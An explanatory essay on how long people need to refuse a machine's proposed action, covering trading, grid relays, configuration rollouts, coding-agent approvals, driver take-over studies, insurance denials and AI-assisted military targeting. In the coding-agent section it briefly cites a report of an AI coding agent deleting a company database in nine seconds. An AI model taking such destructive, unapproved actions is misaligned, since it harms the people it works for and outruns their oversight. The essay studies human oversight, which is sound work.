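# Machine-speed decisions and the time left for people to refuse

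## Refusing a machine's proposal, and why speed matters

Many automated systems give a person the right to object before they act. In an invented example, a web-hosting company runs a program that looks for abandoned customer accounts and deletes them. The program messages the engineer on duty to say that an account has shown no activity for eleven months and that its files will be deleted in thirty seconds unless she objects. She is on the phone and doesn't open the message for forty seconds. She then recognises the customer as a school that uses the account once a year for its exams, and presses "object", but the program had already deleted the files ten seconds before she opened the message, and the company keeps no copy.

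The engineer is the *approver*, the person whose yes or no should decide whether a machine's proposed action goes ahead. The deletion is the *point of no return*, after which nobody can prevent the action or easily undo it. Her *refusal window* was the thirty seconds between the arrival of the message, the first sign she could have noticed, and the deletion. The program's *default on silence*, its rule for what to do if she didn't answer in time, was to run the deletion. Under the opposite rule, an unanswered proposal lapses, and the school would still have its files. The disk would be full of dead accounts, but a hosting company can live with that for a while. In other systems, delay does more harm. Engineers who rank systems by "levels of automation" put the two defaults on different levels.

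The engineer had the right to refuse, the button worked, and nobody overruled her, but she acted too late to help this account. Her objection may still persuade the company to change the rule, which would protect the next school. But a refusal can stop the action at hand only if the person has time to notice the proposal, judge it and answer before the window closes.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) granted that people can in theory criticise what a machine does, but warned that their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". His example was a driver who sees a wall and reacts, but too late to avoid hitting it. Wiener also recognised that the power to stop a machine does little for someone who does not know that it needs stopping. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles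 cannot stand up because the body gets no report of its own position.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into its definition of control, which requires that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Where a decision is irreversible, control exists only before its consequences set in. The paper also distinguishes technical control, meaning that somebody could stop the system, from institutional control, meaning that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. The hosting company had a working stop button and an engineer with the authority to press it, but it had not given her the time to make that decision.

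### From decision to effect

How much time there is to give depends on what lies between a machine's decision and its effect.

When an exchange publishes a price change, a trading firm's computer receives the message and a program works out whether to buy or sell. The order then travels through the exchange's network to the matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that at Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, about ten firms answer a market-data message with an order in under 2,830 nanoseconds in the most active products. The exchange's own equipment takes at least 2,787 of those nanoseconds, so the firms have very little time left to compete over. The fastest firms start sending a reply when only the first bit of the message has arrived. They set the reply's destination while it is being sent, and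 if the reply turns out to be useless, they send it to an address where a network switch discards it.

In practice, it is too late to withdraw an order once it has been matched. Even trading programs sometimes try to cancel before the match and fail. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, studied nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed ones such as cancellations that the exchange rejected as too late. In races to trade on or cancel an outdated price, the winner's most common lead over the next firm was 5 to 10 microseconds.

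A protective relay monitors the current and voltage on a power line. When the measurements match the pattern of a fault, such as a short circuit to the ground, the relay sends a trip signal to a circuit breaker, whose contacts open and cut the current. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* describes a 2019 fault in New Mexico in which the relay at one end of the line decided to trip in 1.56 milliseconds and the fault was cleared after 24.36. The breaker's moving parts took up most of that time, so a faster relay would save almost none. Waiting for a person to approve the trip would make the fault last many times longer.

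A tripped breaker can close again, but the consequences of the trip may be harder to undo. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes a power line that suffered six faults in 82 seconds as its breakers automatically reclosed. Protection equipment cleared each fault in 42 to 66 milliseconds. But controls at nearby data centres counted the voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

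A software configuration change gives running programs a new setting, such as one that turns a feature off. An engineer or another program submits the change, a distribution system copies it to the servers, and the servers apply it to the traffic they handle. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, described a system that spreads a setting "within seconds to the entire fleet". One change in December 2025 went out at 08:47 and had reached every server by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, too late to stop it from spreading, and they reversed the change at 09:11.

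Unlike the relay, Cloudflare's system has no physical need to act this fast. Cloudflare called the speed a feature because it lets the company react quickly across its whole network, but conceded that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary". By spring 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most of its internal configuration changes gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback.

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. The user writes a request, and the model produces a tool call, which is an instruction to run a command, read a file or contact a service. The agent's software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces another call or a final answer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers' use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median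 request led to 2 tool calls, but a few very long requests raised the mean to 10.8. Half of the calls finished within 0.3 seconds. Reading a file has no meaningful point of no return, but a deletion may reach one almost at once, as in the case reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Coding agents can ask the user for permission before running a tool call, but most calls run without waiting for anyone. Zhu and colleagues took about 253,000 Codex calls and subtracted the time each command ran from the total time between call and result. The remainder, which would include any wait for a person's approval, had a median of 0.13 seconds, too short for anyone to have read the command. In August 2026, Anthropic went further and removed the user from routine approvals by default. It announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*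 (2026) that new sessions on its individual and team plans would send each tool call to a classifier, a separate program that blocks calls that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The table lists these durations beside the time people take. In *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017), the physicist Neil Johnson puts the limit of a person's real-time response at about one second.

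| Event | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest trading firms answer a price message | under 2.83 microseconds | Deutsche Börse |
| Winner's lead in the most common trading race | 5–10 microseconds | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Relay decides to open a breaker | 1.56 milliseconds | T&D World |
| Protection clears a fault on a power line | 42–66 milliseconds | NERC |
| AI agent's tool call | median 0.3 seconds; one in ten takes 13.6 seconds or more | Zhu and colleagues |
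| Person's real-time response | about 1 second | Johnson |
| Configuration change reaches a whole network | seconds, at most about a minute | Cloudflare |
| User sends a coding agent the next message | median 1.4 minutes; one in a hundred takes 13.9 hours or more | Zhu and colleagues |
| Staff reverse a faulty configuration change | 24 minutes after its release | Cloudflare |
| Longest 1 percent of coding-agent sessions | 206 hours (over eight days) or more | Zhu and colleagues |

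These figures do not all measure the same thing. The trading numbers describe the fastest firms, and the two configuration figures come from a single day. The gap before a user's next message includes reading, typing and no doubt breaks, so it overstates how long a plain yes or no would take. But better measurement would hardly change the entries at the top of the table. About 350,000 of the Eurex reactions, or fifteen line faults of the longest duration NERC lists, would fit into Johnson's one second, so nobody can approve such actions one at a time.

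Tool calls, by contrast, can take about as long as a person takes to respond, and a pause usually doesn't disrupt any physical process. An agent can wait at an approval prompt all night while its user sleeps, but the number of prompts is a problem for the user.

### Shorter deadlines and more decisions

*Tempo compression*, the shrinking of the time available for each decision, therefore happens in two ways. A machine may leave less time before each action takes effect, as the relay and the trading program do, or it may give more proposals to the same person. Someone who receives 20 proposals in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If she receives 600, she has 48 seconds for each, even though none of them has a deadline.

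*Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis from 2026, treats speed and volume together when it describes the difficulty of overseeing agents that work "at superhuman speed and scale", including agents that interact with other agents and with their own subagents. Separating them helps because a longer deadline doesn't reduce the volume. If each of the 600 proposals deserves two minutes of thought, the approver needs twenty hours a day, and extra time per proposal only lengthens the queue.

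Claude Code offers some evidence of how the volume of requests affects people who approve them without time pressure. Its users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic says they face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. In a more telling test, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

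Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces the prompts, and the testers may have been careless from the start because none of their own code was at stake. Neither point readily explains why they got worse, though tiredness after a long session could look much like the effect of many prompts. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but the contrast suggests that the same users do exercise judgement when a question is large enough to be worth reading.

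Grouping many small actions into one larger decision can also give people more time to decide. The 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden collapse in US share prices, lasted on the order of a thousand seconds. That was long enough for people to notice the crash as a whole and respond, though no one could have judged the individual orders quickly enough.

### Four kinds of remedy

Designers and regulators have four broad ways to deal with a window that is too short:

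- They can stop everyone with a *halt*, or circuit breaker, a rule that suspends activity for all participants when some measurement crosses a threshold.
- They can delay each action, whether by a *speed bump* of microseconds on a trading venue, a *waiting period* in which people can object, or a *staged release* that sends a change to a few machines first.
- They can decide in advance, by setting an *advance limit* that the machine enforces without asking them again.
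- They can undo the action afterwards, if there is still something to restore.

The methods often appear together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers security software that must, for instance, cut off a computer while it is leaking data. It argues that requiring approval for every such step would be an empty formality, which organisations would soon drop. Instead, it says, an accountable person should decide beforehand which actions the software may take at speed, and allow only those that the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the software may not take it. Deciding in advance therefore depends on being able to undo actions, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that rollback may be impossible once an agent has taken an irreversible action.

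A delay helps an approver only if it gives a person enough time to act. The US stock-market speed bump that Johnson discusses delays messages by 350 microseconds. That is enough to change which trading program comes first, but a person would need about three thousand times as long to object.

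## How much time a refusal takes

Even the one second that a person needs to react to a signal is usually too short for a refusal, because reacting is only part of it. The approver has to notice the proposal, understand what it would do, decide whether to allow it and send the answer. The machine then has to act on that answer. For the refusal to work, the window must be at least as long as all of this together:

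*refusal window ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to send the order + time for the order to take effect*

If the engineer at the hosting company had been looking at her screen, she might have noticed the program's message within three seconds. But finding out who owned the account could easily have taken a minute, and with a thirty-second window to refuse, the school would still have lost its files.

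The time an order needs to take effect is easy to overlook because the approver has already done her part. In December 2025, Cloudflare's staff reversed a faulty change 21 minutes after declaring an incident, though they presumably spent some of that time finding the cause.

An approver can save time by refusing first and thinking afterwards, as a driver does when braking for an unidentified shape in the road. This works when a needless refusal does little harm. Otherwise, the approver has to understand the proposal before answering, which can take far longer than the reaction itself.

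Each part of the sum also varies from case to case, so average times are a poor guide. Suppose the window is 30 seconds, and an approver needs 15 seconds to understand a proposal, decide and send an answer that takes effect at once. Nine times out of ten she is at her desk and notices the proposal in 2 seconds. The tenth time she is away and notices it after 62. On average she takes 8 seconds to notice and 23 seconds in all, which is within the window, yet she misses one proposal in ten. The 13 seconds left over in each of the other nine cases can't be carried over to the tenth.

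Checking each part separately doesn't solve this. If a designer gives each of the five parts a time limit that it meets 95 times in 100, at least one part will overrun in about 23 cases in 100, assuming the parts' times vary independently. A quick part can sometimes make up for a slow one. But one cause often delays several parts. For example, a tired approver may notice late, read slowly and hesitate in the same case.

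### Drivers taking over from automation

Researchers have measured much of this sum in cars. When a partly self-driving car can't handle a situation, the driver has to take over, usually after the car issues a take-over request. The *take-over time* runs from that request, or from when the danger appears if there is no request, until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and five used a real car. They yielded 520 average take-over times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

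The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.45 seconds across the averages, and individual drivers varied more than that. Conditions with slower averages also tended to have a wider spread between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82. The averages leave out drivers who never responded, for whom the window was certainly too short. Zhang and colleagues warn that collisions depend on the unusually slow responses, and that their analysis can't establish how much warning is safe.

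They looked for causes by comparing conditions within the same study, comparing studies with each other, and using a statistical model that combined the two. All three approaches linked urgency to faster responses. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average to take over when a collision was at most about eight seconds away or the experimenter had told them to hurry, and 3.95 seconds when there was little danger. Within the same study, drivers who were given more time took 1.35 seconds longer on average. They apparently used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so take-over times partly reflect how fast people think they need to be.

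Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, again within the same study. Drivers were about one second faster the second time they had to take over. In a few studies, they responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request. An approver who hasn't been told to expect a test, and who gets a silent message on a crowded screen while busy with something else, faces several of the conditions linked to slower responses.

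Take-over times measured in simulators may also differ from those on the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports a mean of just 1.14 seconds across 1,143 take-overs in real cars from four manufacturers. These drivers may have been more alert than people in a laboratory, or the situations may have been simpler. Either way, it is risky to use an average from one setting to set a deadline in another.

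How long people take to respond depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which people braked 0.87 seconds after a bright red stop sign appeared, and another in which drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average. The drivers with the countdown had no reason to hurry, so the second figure doesn't measure how long they needed. But braking at a stop sign requires almost no judgement, whereas taking over in traffic requires finding out where the other cars are, which added about half a second on average. Liang and colleagues note that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position changes little between situations, while the time before they deliberately steer or brake varies much more.

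Even the slower drivers had an easier task than most approvers. The car could no longer drive itself, or soon wouldn't be able to, and they only had to decide how to take over. Someone who reviews a machine's proposal has to work out whether it is wrong, often when it looks reasonable. Take-over times are therefore closer to the minimum time a refusal would take someone already at the controls.

### What people do with more time

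Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly drivers responded, but they also cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly and dangerously, braking or swerving too hard. They conclude that designers should try to give drivers enough time, for example with longer-range sensors, and should not treat a low take-over time as a goal in itself.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and examined how much time would be enough for drivers. They divide the *time budget*, the driver's equivalent of a refusal window, into the take-over time and a buffer after it. The buffer gives the driver time to steady the car and complete a manoeuvre, and it protects people who respond more slowly than expected. Across ten studies that recommended a time budget, the average take-over time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. On average,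 then, drivers first touched the controls in less than a third of the time that researchers considered sufficient. The recommended budgets ranged from 7 to 15 seconds, and each study could choose only from the budgets it had tested.

One of those experiments gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over. Their average take-over times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, so most of the extra time remained after their first response. The experimenters still recommended 15 seconds. In other experiments in the review, people drove more steadily and had fewer accidents when they had longer warnings.

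Beyond some point, more time seems to stop helping. Drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, and safety improves little once they have had time to do everything they can. Liang and colleagues therefore propose, as a hypothesis for future experiments, that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. The rise has better support than the decline, which comes mostly from counting inconvenience and inefficiency as part of the outcome. Experimental results also differ on where the peak lies. One experiment that tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds found 10 seconds acceptable, but older drivers in another preferred 45 seconds over 15.

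A few seconds are enough for some tasks. *The Effects of Time Limitations on Target Identification* describes two experiments with 36 expert image analysts, who had to identify targets in pictures of three quality levels. Limiting them to four seconds per picture did not impair their performance, even on the difficult pictures. However, the analysts were answering a narrow question and had everything they needed in front of them.

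An approver who is short of time is tempted to press "approve", because it is the quickest way to finish and she can do it without understanding the request. The drivers and image analysts could not save time by agreeing with a machine. Their experiments support the claim that people handle difficult situations worse when they have too little time, but don't measure how often hurried people accept bad advice. Anthropic's paid testers could simply agree, and they let more dangerous commands through late in a session, but that test varied the number of prompts, not the time available for each.

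A longer deadline also differs from an enforced wait. An approver given two minutes can still answer at once. An enforced wait, such as an "approve" button that stays grey for twenty seconds, prevents an instant answer but doesn't ensure that she spends the time considering the decision. The driving experiments tested longer deadlines, and their drivers had a strong reason to use the time well because they were about to steer the car themselves. An approver who will never see the result of her decision has less reason to use the time well.

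Enforced waits also use up the approver's working time. Someone who needs 10 seconds per case can answer 360 an hour, but at most 180 if she has to wait 20 seconds on each one.

### When requests queue

An approver who needs 30 seconds per case on average can handle 120 cases an hour. If requests arrived exactly 36 seconds apart and each took exactly 30 seconds, nobody would wait. Real requests come in bunches, and some take much longer than others, so a queue forms at busy times, and the approver can't use her idle minutes to work ahead.

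The simplest mathematical model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones. Call the number of arrivals per hour *a*, the approver's hourly capacity *c*, and the average time from a request's arrival to its answer *W*, in hours. On average, a new request finds *aW* others ahead of it, including the one under review. Each of them takes 1/*c* hours on average, and so does the new request itself:

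*W = (aW + 1) / c*, which rearranges to *W = 1 / (c − a)*

At 100 requests an hour, this gives an average of one twentieth of an hour, or 3 minutes. A new request has five others ahead of it on average, so it waits two and a half minutes and then takes 30 seconds to answer. At 115 requests an hour, an increase of 15 percent, it has 23 others ahead of it, and the average time to an answer quadruples to 12 minutes.

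The same model predicts how many answers would come too late if each proposal had a refusal window of five minutes and the approver took the requests in order:

| Requests per hour | Average number ahead | Average time to answer | Answers later than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 minute | 0.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 3 minutes | 19% |
| 110 | 11 | 6 minutes | 43% |
| 115 | 23 | 12 minutes | 66% |
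| 119 | 119 | 1 hour | 92% |

At 100 requests an hour, answers arrive two minutes before the deadline on average, but almost one in five is late. To answer nearly everything in time, an approver therefore has to be idle for a good part of the day. At 60 requests an hour she is idle half the time, which a manager may see as waste.

These figures depend on how much review times vary and how many people review requests. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the average time to an answer at 115 requests an hour would be 6.25 minutes instead of 12, because no single difficult case could hold up all the others. Adding a second approver instead would cut the average from 12 minutes to slightly under one, if each person took a random half of the requests.

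Above 120 requests an hour, one approver can't keep up. At 130 the backlog grows by ten every hour, and after an eight-hour shift it holds 80 requests, or 40 minutes of work. At 1,200 an hour it grows by 1,080 every hour, unless she cuts her time on each request to 3 seconds.

The model doesn't include this last response because it assumes that review time doesn't depend on queue length. But approvers can see the queue and their managers can count it, so a short queue may mean either that there are enough approvers or that they have stopped reading what they approve.

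### Insurance claims in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the PxDx system at Cigna, a large American health insurer. The software compares the test or treatment a doctor bills for with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list, the software marks the claim for denial, and one of Cigna's own doctors signs the denial. This doctor is the approver, because many states' laws require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

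Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor described selecting 50 at a time and submitting them in about 10 seconds, so the average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for a second. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said the claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

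Denying 300,000 claims takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each. One doctor signed 121,000 denials in two months. Spending 30 seconds on each would have taken about 1,000 hours, roughly three times the hours a full-time employee works in two months.

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software that uses no artificial intelligence and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company said that it pays most claims in the process automatically, that denials through PxDx make up less than 1 percent of all its claims, and that these denials come after patients have been treated. These points limit the harm, but the statement gives no other figure for the time doctors spend.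 The 1.2-second figure comes from spreadsheets that Cigna kept to track how fast its doctors worked, as ProPublica explained in a follow-up.

Nothing in the task required this speed. The treatment was over, and a bill can wait a few days. No deadline forced the doctors to sign in bulk, so longer deadlines wouldn't have changed anything. Former executives said that the usual process for a denial, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had therefore been paying such claims without review. PxDx made denying them cheap enough to be worthwhile. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

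A wrong denial can also be reversed. Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He appealed and lost, but an outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The company estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so the doctor's signature was probably final for most of them.

### Military targets in Gaza and Iran

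Nobody can reverse an air strike. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. In the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was a man. According to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, the officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to a militant group. Checking that the target is a man would catch hardly any of these errors.

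In the Guardian's text of the same testimony, which Ednews reposted, an officer recalled approving "dozens" of targets a day and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, sixty targets a day would take 20 minutes. Unless the officer had a lot of other work, the number of targets doesn't explain why the checks were so short. The report offers another explanation, that the army did not require officers to examine why the machine had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence.

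Israel's military rejects this account and calls the claim that its tools select targets autonomously "completely false" (IDF, 2024). It says its rules require a trained analyst to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it and a commander to decide on the strike. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Neither statement gives a time per target. The 20-second figure comes from an unnamed source, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully check such reports without access to the systems. The two sides may also be describing different things, since the IDF describes its rules and the officers described what they did. Approval by the intelligence officer and the commander would add protection only if they looked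 at the evidence again.

Less is known about how long people spent reviewing targets for the American strikes on Iran in 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

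Readers can infer little about the length of a review from the number of strikes unless they also know the number of reviewers. One person approving all thousand targets in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, though surely no one person did. Fifty teams sharing the work could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners may have approved many of the targets before the war began.

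Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander who led the campaign, said that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that a human always makes the final decision (Harding 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). A spokesman for his command said that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on verification (Bloomberg, reprinted by Jewish World Review). If so, faster software could give reviewers more time per target, but only if the number of targets doesn't grow enough to use up the time saved.

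Critics doubt that this happened. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate its steps. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough.

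Their main example is a primary school in the town of Minab, which US missiles hit on the first day of the war. A UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Maven recommended it as a target, and some staff trusted the software's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes.

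According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, the New York Times reported that investigators blamed human error, because an intelligence agency had supplied coordinates it hadn't updated. The two accounts are compatible, since people failed to correct an old record, the software passed it on, and nobody caught the mistake before the strike.

More time to review Maven's list would not necessarily have saved the school, because the list matched the outdated record. A reviewer needed independent evidence to check them against, such as a recent photograph of the site, and enough time to look at it. Bloomberg reported that the military's specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the attack, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

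## Whether silence counts as consent

Cigna's software could deny a claim only after a doctor signed off, even if the doctor looked at it briefly. The program that deleted the school's files could act without a signature if nobody objected within thirty seconds.

Engineers put these two rules on neighbouring steps of a ten-level scale that the American engineer Thomas Sheridan developed in the 1970s. At level 1 a person does all the work, and at level 10 the machine decides everything and ignores the person. In the version that Dekker and Woods reprint in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), the middle of the scale runs as follows:

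- At level 5, the machine carries out its suggestion only if the person approves.
- At level 6, the machine gives the person a limited time to veto the action and then goes ahead.
- At level 7, the machine acts and then has to inform the person.

Aviation researchers call level 5 *management by consent*. They call it *management by exception* when the machine may start on its own and the person steps in only if something looks wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes a similar distinction for security software between "approved autonomy", in which a person approves each action, and "bounded autonomy", in which a person can veto or halt the software while it works.

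### What a missed deadline does

Suppose the hosting company's program proposes 1,000 deletions a year, and 20 of them would destroy files that somebody still needs. The engineer has thirty seconds to answer each proposal. She answers nine out of ten in time, and those answers are always right. If the company cuts the deadline to ten seconds, she answers only half in time.

| Rule | 90% answered in time | 50% answered in time |
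|---|---|---|
| Level 5: silence blocks | 98 useful deletions blocked, no harmful ones run | 490 useful deletions blocked, no harmful ones run |
| Level 6: silence permits | 2 harmful deletions run | 10 harmful deletions run |
| Level 7: she learns afterwards | 20 harmful deletions run | 20 harmful deletions run |

At level 5, haste uses up the company's disk space. At level 6, it prevents her from refusing. At level 7, she never had time to refuse, so the deadline makes no difference and she can only try to repair the damage.

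Which default is better depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *b* be the share of harmful proposals, *H* the cost of carrying out a harmful one, and *D* the cost of blocking a useful one. An unanswered proposal costs *bH* on average if silence permits it and *(1 − b)D* if silence blocks it. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*H / D > (1 − b) / b*

If 2 percent of proposals are harmful, there are 49 harmless proposals for every harmful one. Silence should therefore block a proposal if losing a customer's files is more than 49 times as bad as keeping a dead account on the disk. A shorter deadline doesn't change which default is better, but it leaves more proposals unanswered, so the wrong default does more harm.

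The formula assumes that harmful proposals are no more likely than others to go unanswered. But harmful proposals may take longer to judge, as the school's account would have, and so go unanswered more often, which would strengthen the case for blocking.

Blocking an action has little downside only if the system has a *safe holding state*, in which it can wait without harm while people decide. For example, a disk can stay full of dead accounts in the meantime. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in companies, requires a person's approval for actions such as permanently blocking a bank account. If nobody answers in time, the system either cancels the action or holds it, depending on the company's configuration. Holding is gentler because people can still approve or reject the action later.

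Diplomats often deliberately treat silence as consent. Under a *silence procedure*, the chair of an international body circulates a draft and sets a deadline, and the draft passes unless a member objects in time. The UN General Assembly adopted the procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting, and gave members at least 72 hours to object. In February 2003, NATO's secretary general used it for a plan to prepare the defence of Turkey and gave members a weekend to respond. France and Belgium objected on Monday morning, and the plan stalled for almost a week.

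A silence procedure saves meetings, and it can work fairly because members have days to respond, staff to read the draft, and the power to stop it with a single letter. Some blockchain systems also rely on objection periods that last for days. Still, a silent government may agree with the draft, dislike it but not enough to be seen blocking it, or not have read it. A chair can usually discount the last possibility after 72 hours, but if the deadline is fifteen seconds, the government most likely hasn't read the draft.

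### Pilots who had to approve

So far the engineer has never made a mistake when she answered in time. Research on airline pilots gives reason to doubt that real approvers are so reliable.

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots and found a strong preference for automation that waits for approval, most often for reasons of control. The preference shifted towards automation that starts on its own when time was short, the workload was high or the task was unimportant. Leaving unimportant tasks to a machine makes sense, but a pilot who is too busy to approve an action is probably also too busy to notice that it needs a veto.

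People who supervised drones in a later experiment, *Teammates Instead of Tools*, felt similarly. They performed better and with less stress when the drone acted once they consented, or unless they vetoed it, than when they did more of the work themselves. The veto was slightly more stressful than consent, though, and one participant complained of "not having any control and just reviewing".

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how much control consent gives people. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while air traffic control sent them clearances (instructions about where and how to fly). The aircraft's systems could carry these out only with the pilot's consent. Each descent contained a different problem that the pilot could have stopped by refusing or intervening.

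In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) report that pilots often missed problems, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. Some of the problems lay in the instruction itself, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. Others arose because the automation carried out a sensible instruction in an unexpected way. The pilots did worst when the automation did more than they expected.

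*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes how a pilot can approve a change without knowing it. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the descent, because a new runway often means an approach from the other direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, however, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. The pilot meant to change only the runway but has also approved the deletion, and a longer deadline helps only if she knows there is something else to check.

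People can also miss an error when they look in the right place. Olson reports that nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed missed the error, because the display was cluttered with similar numbers. When a system loaded clearances automatically, pilots were less likely to notice that a "descent" would take them upwards. After the aircraft started to climb, some tried to fix the autopilot, though it was working correctly.

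Trust also mattered. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) linked missed problems to high trust in air traffic control and to low trust in the automation. The second link is surprising because pilots who distrust the automation might be expected to check more carefully.

Every descent contained a problem, so the pilots had more reason to be suspicious than on an ordinary flight. That makes it hard to dismiss their misses as a product of the experiment. Olson also describes a real accident in which haste played a part. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected change of approach that left them short of time. They set the flight computer to head for the beacon "R" instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned almost completely around. The crew took nearly a minute to notice. By then they had descended among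 mountains, and the aircraft crashed.

### Intervening too early or too late

The pilots had to judge one proposal at a time, but a person who supervises by exception sees no proposals and has to decide when a situation has become bad enough to justify stepping in.

In the 1990s, Dekker and Woods studied how air traffic controllers would decide whether to intervene in a proposed system that let aircraft choose their own routes. Instead of directing every flight, controllers would step in only when something went wrong. The researchers showed four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a picture of a future radar screen, taught them the proposed rules, and then introduced an incident. One aircraft in two crossing streams of traffic lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after announcing a climb.

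The group couldn't work out how high the aircraft was or where it would go. One controller proposed taking control of all incoming traffic, but others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and waste airspace. If every pilot announced each manoeuvre instead, the messages would overwhelm a busy controller. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft could push them into the path of the rest. A general warning wouldn't help much, because nobody knew what to warn about. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

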